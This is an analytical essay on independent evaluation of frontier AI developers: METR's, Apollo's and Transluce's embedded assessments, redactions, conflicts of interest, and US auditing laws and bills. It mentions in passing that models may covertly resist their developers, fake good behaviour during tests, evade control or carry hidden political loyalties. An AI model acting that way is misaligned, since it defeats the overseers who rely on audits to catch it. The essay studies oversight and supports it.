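METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

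Two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

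METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The evaluators therefore had to use a lot of judgement.

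Readers cannot check most of that judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a believable reason in a study of how fast its research is going. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Unconscious bias of the kind Bazerman described can most easily affect judgement when evidence is ambiguous, and here outsiders cannot examine the evidence to see whether they would interpret it differently.

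METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether the findings depended on it, which limits the damage. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the assessment at least know that a lot is missing, whereas investors before 2008 usually did not know which ratings a bank had rejected.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that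 one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An evaluator with only public documents could not have noticed this difference, and Anthropic did not stop METR from disclosing it.

METR had worked under more restrictive terms on another part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. METR based the review only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

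A developer's veto can influence a review even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator who wants to publish may avoid writing anything likely to provoke it. A veto also makes the published record hard to interpret. If a developer vetoed one of three reviews, the public would see the other two and would not know about the third. Letting evaluators disclose vetoes would solve the second problem but not the first.

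### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research and METR test models for dangerous behaviour. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the models' internal workings.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Payment from OpenAI |
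|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Unconfirmed |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internal workings of models | Unconfirmed |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Unconfirmed |
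| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | None |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment for it, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI pays the other three. METR refuses money from Anthropic, but its work at OpenAI falls under a separate agreement, which may have different terms.

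Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor whose client might buy it has a possible sale at stake as well as its fee.

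OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, and they give OpenAI less power than Enron had in practice over Carl Bass. However, if a developer cited confidentiality to refuse someone, the evaluator would find it hard to challenge the decision, even if the developer's real objection was that the person had been difficult before.

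Transluce will see the raw chains of thought of OpenAI's models, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the training run that the agreement covers.

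Critics told NPR that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

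Messages and informal conversations were important in the earlier failures. Much of the best evidence against Andersen and the rating agencies came from internal e-mails that investigators obtained but auditors would not normally have seen. An employee who thinks a safety test was rigged is also the most likely to stay silent if management has to know about any conversation with the evaluator.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the system's records. If no records survive and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes,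 but it also lets OpenAI block publication of facts that exist only in employees' memories.

Apollo's redaction terms are better than a general right to edit. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to judge its work. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions.

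Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But in September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that some of the most severe risks may arise from internal use, often long before a model's release. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its developers, it would have to leave the result out of its public report.

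Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions to the same committee. In this respect the pilot improves on Enron's audit, in which Andersen kept its partners' reservations from the audit committee, but the improvement only helps if the committee acts on what it learns.

Apollo wrote in a September article that meaningful testing required the same access as an employee's. Two months later, it accepted what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access" for six people over four months. This was probably a sensible compromise, since Apollo had worked with OpenAI before and insisted on its right to explain the limits publicly. It also shows that OpenAI had the stronger bargaining position. Mowshowitz points out that nobody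 was forcing OpenAI to let in any evaluators, and an evaluator that refused the terms would have lost its chance to see anything.

### What refusing fees leaves in place

An evaluator that takes no fee can still want other things from a developer, so the value of keeping the client, *V* in DeAngelo's inequality, has to include all of them.

METR says that companies it has worked with, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, have provided access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The tokens support METR's wider work as well as its reviews of those companies. METR could use other funding to buy tokens for released models, but only the developer can supply an unreleased one.

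An evaluator can also depend financially on a developer's employees. Transluce received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were unrestricted donations from their personal holdings, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. By comparison, the average client in Reynolds and Francis's study made up about 8% of the business of the local office that audited it.

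The comparison exaggerates the danger in one way, because Anthropic's managers cannot stop these donations by dismissing Transluce, and some employees may give because they want someone to criticise their employer. But the donors' wealth may depend heavily on Anthropic's value, and they could stop giving if they thought Transluce's criticism unfair. Because the 32% comes from employees of OpenAI's competitor, the donations could make Transluce's work at OpenAI too harsh if they influence it at all. In a review of Anthropic, the risk would be that Transluce is too lenient.

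Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when making the donation, so its percentages leave out gifts from people who had just left. They also leave out grants from charities whose founders own shares in a developer, unless the charity itself was closely affiliated with a developer.

Evaluators' staff also have their own interests, since their next job may be at the company they are reviewing. Researchers who can assess the most advanced models have skills that developers want, and developers can pay much more than a non-profit. Duncan had a similar personal stake at Andersen, where his career depended on keeping Enron as a client.

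### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve members, sets out its independence rules in a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The standard ends with a checklist of questions based on these conditions. METR used the checklist for a report on four developers in May 2026, and Transluce plans to use it for the OpenAI pilot.

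In AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories called on developers to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees. They wanted redactions to be limited in time and made only for purposes such as protecting intellectual property, privacy and security. They also asked for funding that would continue even if an evaluator reached unflattering conclusions. Three of Transluce's leaders signed in a personal capacity. Transluce says its own access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's.

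The letter rules out payment "or other reward" that depends on the findings, but a developer could still pay a fixed price agreed in advance. This would stop a developer from paying extra for a favourable report. Andersen's audit fee did not depend on its opinion either, but Andersen risked losing the next year's fee if it objected.

Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1's 19 pages leave out the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, and that about a third of its 39 references are to its members' own work. His most convincing objection is to the checklist's question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous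 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI consultant who had contributed to GPT-4o's safety documentation later helped write a Transluce report evaluating that model. And a researcher who had left OpenAI joined METR and worked on its report about four developers, including OpenAI, but the report's checklist omitted his recent job.

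None of these examples shows that anyone changed a finding. In the first, Bak-Coleman relies on METR's own published disclosures, so METR did not hide the job talks. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers all three cases, and he claims only that no specific question would catch them. Still, people filling in forms tend to disclose only what they are asked about. A question about the past four years and any current job offers would be easy to add.

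Disclosure also leaves the conflicted person on the team. Recusal is stricter, and Transluce already recuses anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it from evaluating that developer's systems. Extending this to everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would deprive evaluations of expertise, because the developers employ many of the people who know how these models are trained. In DeAngelo's terms, the rule might raise *r*, the chance that an evaluator reports a problem, but lower *d*, the chance that it finds one.

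Bak-Coleman mentions a compromise from medicine. On panels that write American heart disease guidelines, a member with a tie to a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former employee explain the developer's systems while others judged the risk. Job offers are easier to handle, since an evaluator can ask its staff not to negotiate with a developer during an assessment or for some time afterwards. OpenAI's protocol for its four assessors includes provisions on cooling-off periods, which normally delay such job changes.

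He also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under review from financially controlling the evaluator, but doesn't bar a competitor from doing so. The evaluator must disclose a competitor's stake but can still do the assessment under AEF-1. For example, if Anthropic still holds the Goodfire shares it bought in 2025, Goodfire would have to disclose that stake when assessing one of Anthropic's competitors.

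His objection about future access is the hardest to answer. A disclosure form can reveal a job offer, but not what a developer will do next year if it dislikes a report. In its letter, the Forum asks developers not to retaliate, and a lawsuit or a cancelled grant would be visible. Retaliation is harder to detect when a developer simply doesn't invite an evaluator back, because it can always say that it wanted different expertise. Evaluators cannot fix this with a better standard, since only the developer, or someone with power over it, can guarantee that they will be invited back.

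### Ties to effective altruism

Bak-Coleman (2026) also objects to the evaluators' origins. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* traces connections among AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism and the Forum's members. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropy linked to effective altruism. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had similar ties to them.

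Bak-Coleman accepts that a map of connections cannot show how much influence passes along each of them, and says he is as concerned with public trust as with actual influence. He uses METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts. Many readers would probably trust it materially less.

The same ties have drawn criticism in Washington, where Curi reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. This criticism implies the opposite error from the concern about financial interests. Sharing financial interests with developers would tend to make evaluators too lenient and lead to false clearances, while belonging to a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes would tend to make them exaggerate the danger and raise false alarms. The two biases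 might partly cancel out, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

They could also combine to favor Anthropic in particular. An evaluator might believe that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic takes the danger more seriously than its competitors do. It could then publish alarming conclusions about AI in general while giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt on a close question. This would be a selection effect in Puig's sense, like the "shared outlook" that Charles Brower thinks explains arbitrators' dissents. Refusing Anthropic's fees would not remove the effect, because the evaluator already held these beliefs when Anthropic invited it. There is no direct evidence that METR judges Anthropic more gently than other developers. Comparing METR's reviews would not easily settle the question, because the developers differ in how safe they are and in how much they let METR see.

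### What unwelcome findings can show

In the evaluators' defense, most of the facts against them come from their own disclosures. Transluce published its donors' share of revenue and the restrictions on its pilot, and METR published the extent of Anthropic's redactions. Andersen's clients and the buyers of mortgage securities learned much less, and often only after the collapse.

Anthropic's other evaluators are SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it looks for evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for instance when a model fakes good behaviour, and who hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Few organisations have this expertise, and many of those that do have some history with the developers. A reviewer with no connection to the field would be easier to trust but might find few problems.

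METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but published its review of the original alongside an updated review so that readers could see what had been wrong. Andersen, by contrast, kept its objections to Enron's 1997 accounts private.

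In a harsher review in October, Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

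In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These reviews show that METR does not approve whatever Anthropic sends it, but they are weaker evidence that it is fully independent. In all three, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or methods and then agreed that the current risk was low. An honest evaluator would write this if the risk was low and the argument for it was poor, but an evaluator worried about losing access might write something similar, because criticism of an argument harms a developer much less than a finding that its model is too dangerous to use.

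Some criticism may be useful to the developer. Simunic and Stein described managers who buy credibility by hiring a strict auditor, and a developer that accepts criticism in public looks more trustworthy than one that receives only praise. A critical review is therefore weaker evidence of the evaluator's courage the more the developer benefits from it.

Suppose a fully independent evaluator would publish criticism of this kind in 70% of reviews, and a somewhat dependent one in 50%. Each critical review then multiplies the odds that the evaluator is independent by 1.4, and three multiply them by about 2.7. Now suppose the independent evaluator would advise against using a model in 20% of reviews, and the dependent one in only 2%. A single such finding would multiply the odds by ten. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a finding that is damaging to the developer is stronger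 evidence of independence than criticism that either evaluator would often publish.

METR kept its access to Anthropic after publishing the May review. It began its eleven weeks there in August, and Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. One case cannot show whether Anthropic would have been as welcoming after a finding that stopped a release.

Even an evaluator with no conflicts would find it hard to give a definite verdict. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. Developers do not yet make standardised, verifiable claims, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A company's auditor can at least compare the accounts with accepted accounting principles. An AI evaluator who reports that the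 risk is low is giving an opinion, and when the developer has redacted most of the evidence, the public cannot assess the argument and has to decide whether to trust the evaluator.

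## Laws that would license private AI auditors

METR, Apollo and Transluce work inside AI developers by invitation, on terms the developers largely set. Several American laws and bills would have the state approve auditors, but under most of them the developer would still choose and pay its auditor.

A licensed verifier, called an independent verification organization in the bills, is a private body that a government approves to certify developers. The government decides what result it wants, such as a tolerable level of risk, and the verifiers work out how to test for it. The developer then hires one of the approved verifiers.

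### The case for licensed verifiers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, links the idea of licensing private AI auditors to Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball. Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds accountable. Ball, a policy writer, argued for a version he calls "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

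Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Private verifiers are closer to the technology and can revise a test without waiting for a new law. Supporters also expect competition between verifiers to improve their standards.

The arguments about expertise and speed are strong. If a law listed the required tests, developers could also train their models to pass them. The argument about competition is weaker, because the verifiers would compete for developers' business. When Fitch competed with Moody's and S&P for issuers' business, ratings became less accurate. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing lenient verifiers and revoking their licences.

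### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. An earlier draft from June, called the Great American AI Act, would have given the licensing power to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill would give it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

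The bill would require two kinds of audit. A developer of advanced models that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence. A developer that has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also need a licensed verifier, which would judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

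The developer hires both the yearly auditor and the licensed verifier. In the yearly audit, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. For licensed verifiers, the bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. A strict reading of that requirement could exclude much of the field, since even Transluce received more than a third of its 2025 revenue from employees of two developers.

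The bill does more about access and publication than about how verifiers are selected. A licensed verifier could ask for unredacted records and staff interviews, and a developer that refused could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so the developer could not edit it first.

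The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove trade secrets and a few other kinds of information, but the public version would have to describe and justify the redactions. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who opted in, could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they thought too broad. METR had no similar way to appeal when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence.

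The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, much as the engineering colleges re-measured pollution in Gujarat. The wording seems to let a different verifier do this. The bill does not require any such checks, though frequent, unpredictable ones would be one of its best safeguards.

After an unfavourable report, the verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have two weeks to describe what it had done or planned to do. The report alone would not stop the model, but if the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

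Many hidden loyalties would fall outside the bill. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons, certain serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. This definition would not cover a model that quietly steered voters towards one party, and the verifier would have no clear duty to look for such behaviour.

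### What a lenient verifier could lose

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if, for example, its methods became obsolete or its independence was compromised. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule resembles DeAngelo's collateral bond, because a verifier could lose its whole business over one lenient report.

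But the bill would bar anyone from suing a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed it.

There is a reasonable case for immunity, since a verifier with 50 employees could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work if it were liable. But rating agencies also had little to fear from lawsuits before 2008, because courts often treated ratings as opinions protected as free speech. In the earlier example of DeAngelo's inequality, an auditor that stayed silent lost $200 million if exposed, or $10 million on average, while reporting cost it $24 million. If half of the $200 million came from lawsuits, immunity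 would cut the average cost of silence to $5 million.

The main deterrent would therefore have to be the threat of losing the licence, which is credible only if there are enough verifiers. If only three could examine the largest developers, revoking one licence might leave a developer with no suitable verifier to hire, so the Under Secretary might hesitate to do it. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence, so Congress would at least learn if there were too few.

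The bill also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier or make the developer explain why. A listed American company that changes its financial auditor must disclose recent disagreements with the old one. The Under Secretary could write a similar rule for AI developers, but the bill does not require one.

### State laws

States have acted faster than Congress, though most have done less than the FRONTIER Act would.

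| Law | What it does about AI auditors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly outside audits of frontier developers | Enacted in 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Creates a voluntary system of approved verifiers | Signed in September 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones | Signed in September 2026 |
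| Connecticut's pilot | Lets a state department approve up to five verifiers | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of licensed verifiers | Enacted in 2026 |

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers from injury lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a much-changed version became law on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers reported that the bill failed.

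The signed version of California's SB 813 is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency will set requirements for verifiers' expertise, methods and independence. The bill's liability shield had been removed by July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed it. Under the July version, a seven-member commission, with two seats for AI companies, would have written the standards and the procedures for removing auditors. Grounds for removal included conflicts of interest and misleading reports.

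The companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits in California, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for auditors' independence. Virginia's commission had until 1 November 2026 to report on whether licensing is feasible, according to PRIA, a service that tracks legislation.

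The FRONTIER Act would override some of these laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says that states could not impose new catastrophic-risk audit requirements on developers, and names the Illinois law as a target. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue for penalties. But if the federal government licensed lenient verifiers, Illinois could not require stricter ones.

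### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks for:

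- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation by the industry. The accord's text says laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

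Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from formal standards, but her criticism is sound. Her example is a firm that evaluates controls it helped design, which is close to what Andersen did with Enron's Raptors. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

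The board committee resembles an audit committee under Sarbanes-Oxley, but it may not have the same power to hire the auditor. As Mascellino describes the accord, the committee would oversee the auditors' work and receive their reports, which leaves open whether managers could choose the auditors.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is still no deadline for finishing the audit, so the committee could first meet before it has an audit to read. The evaluators already working at Anthropic and OpenAI might count as external auditors under such loose terms, in which case those companies may not have to change much.

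### Certificates with legal value

A certificate that protects a developer in court would be worth buying even if nobody trusted it. Regulations gave high credit ratings a similar value before 2008. Suppose a certificate costs $5 million and everyone knows that the verifier approves every model. It wouldn't impress customers, but developers would still buy it if it saved them $100 million in damages.

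California's original shield had this weakness. Connecticut's pilot has a milder version, since a certificate would help a developer in court without fully protecting it. The FRONTIER Act seems to avoid the problem, because the sponsors' summary mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers. But any law that requires an audit creates some demand for lenient auditors, because a developer that would rather not be audited will look for the easiest audit that satisfies the law.

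A voluntary system without legal benefits has the opposite problem. Developers would pay for a certificate only if it impressed someone, so they would have a reason to choose a verifier that people trusted. But a developer with something to hide could decline to take part.

An official licence may also make the public trust a certificate too much, as S&P warned about assigned ratings in 2010. The July version of SB 813 required a prominent notice that publishing a standard did not mean the state endorsed any AI system, but few customers are likely to read the notice.

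### Shopping for a verifier

The FRONTIER Act would make the simplest kind of rating shopping difficult, because a licensed verifier's formal report would go straight to the government and the developer could not hide it. But the developer could still compare verifiers before hiring one. Each verifier would need a written plan of its tests and methods to get a licence, and the developer could ask bidders to explain theirs. If the developer could run the same tests on its own model, it would know the likely results in advance, as banks did when they used the rating agencies' software.

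Verifiers could honestly disagree a lot when applying the bill's standard. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. A verifier that puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% would count an expected loss of $60 billion and approve the precautions. One that puts it at 8% would count $160 billion and reject them. Nobody could easily prove either wrong, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one without asking it to change its estimate.

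Limiting the number of verifiers, as Connecticut does, gives developers fewer to choose from, but it also makes each licence harder to revoke. Assigning verifiers to developers would address shopping more directly. AI Frontiers notes that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under the current schemes, so none of these schemes goes as far as the Senate's 2010 plan to assign credit rating agencies.

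### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a model's risk would have to pay the resulting claims, so it would have a reason to hire a strict auditor and to charge more to insure a dangerous model. Rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to repay investors' losses when they rated a bond too highly.

The objection is that an insurer's losses are capped, while the harm from a catastrophe may not be. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, so it would not spend more than that to remove the danger. Removing it would be worth $100 million a year to the public. A higher limit would help, but only up to the amount the insurer could pay.

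Insurers can also be badly wrong about rare events. The American insurer AIG had its own money at stake when it sold protection on CDOs before 2008, and it still needed a government rescue. Developers would prefer the cheapest policy, which might come from the insurer with the most optimistic estimate. That insurer could collect premiums for many years before it suffered for its mistake.

Insurance also depends on victims being able to sue. A patient harmed by a chatbot's medical advice may be able to prove the harm, but a claim would be much harder to bring if a model's hidden loyalty shifted an election. Insurance is therefore more promising for covering common, moderate harms than for replacing audits of the most serious ones.

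### Stronger private audits

Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but make it clearer how thorough each audit was. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They also want audits to cover internal use of models, security and how companies make safety decisions, as well as released products.

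A public scale would help with Desai's complaint that two very different audits could satisfy the same promise. But a level describes how much an auditor examined, not how strictly it judged what it found, so an auditor hoping to be hired again could carry out a deep audit and still resolve doubtful findings in the developer's favor. The highest level is the most relevant to hidden loyalties, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the technology for it is not ready.

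Of the proposed funding sources, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy would fit the FRONTIER Act well, because the bill already has the government collect registration fees from developers. Developers would no longer pay verifiers directly, but they could still choose lenient ones, so Congress would also have to change how verifiers are selected.

### An industry body

American brokerages must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. It is funded mainly by members' fees and supervised by the SEC. A brokerage cannot choose its inspector or dismiss one it finds too strict. A similar body for AI could assign examiners to developers, pay the examiners from compulsory fees, and recruit experts more flexibly than a government agency can.

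The main difficulty is the small number of developers. FINRA has thousands of members, so few of them can influence it much alone. If the six companies that signed the accord split an AI body's costs equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget, twice the share that an average client provided in the audit offices Reynolds and Francis studied. The companies could not withhold compulsory fees, but they could coordinate to resist strict rules. Congress ended the accounting profession's self-regulation in 2002 because it had not prevented Enron.

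The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop safety standards. It could grow into an industry body, but it does not yet have compulsory membership, outside supervision or the power to punish anyone.

### Government auditors

Government auditors would not need developers' fees or invitations. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei compared advanced models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but he proposed that a qualified third party do the testing. Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, each developer would engage evaluators who have no financial interest in it and are largely free to publish their concerns. The framework would give evaluators more freedom to publish than Anthropic gave METR, but developers would still choose their evaluators.

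The usual objection to government auditors is that agencies cannot match developers' salaries and would struggle to keep up with the technology. Governments could reduce this problem by inspecting private auditors instead of replacing them, as the PCAOB does with apparent success.

Political control is harder to fix. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a presidential appointee, would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes verifiers' licences. A private verifier that found a model secretly loyal to the administration would have to report it to an official who could put the verifier out of business. Government auditors would have the same problem, since their superiors might be the people who wanted the model to be loyal.

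## Would an audit team named by rival factions remove the conflict?

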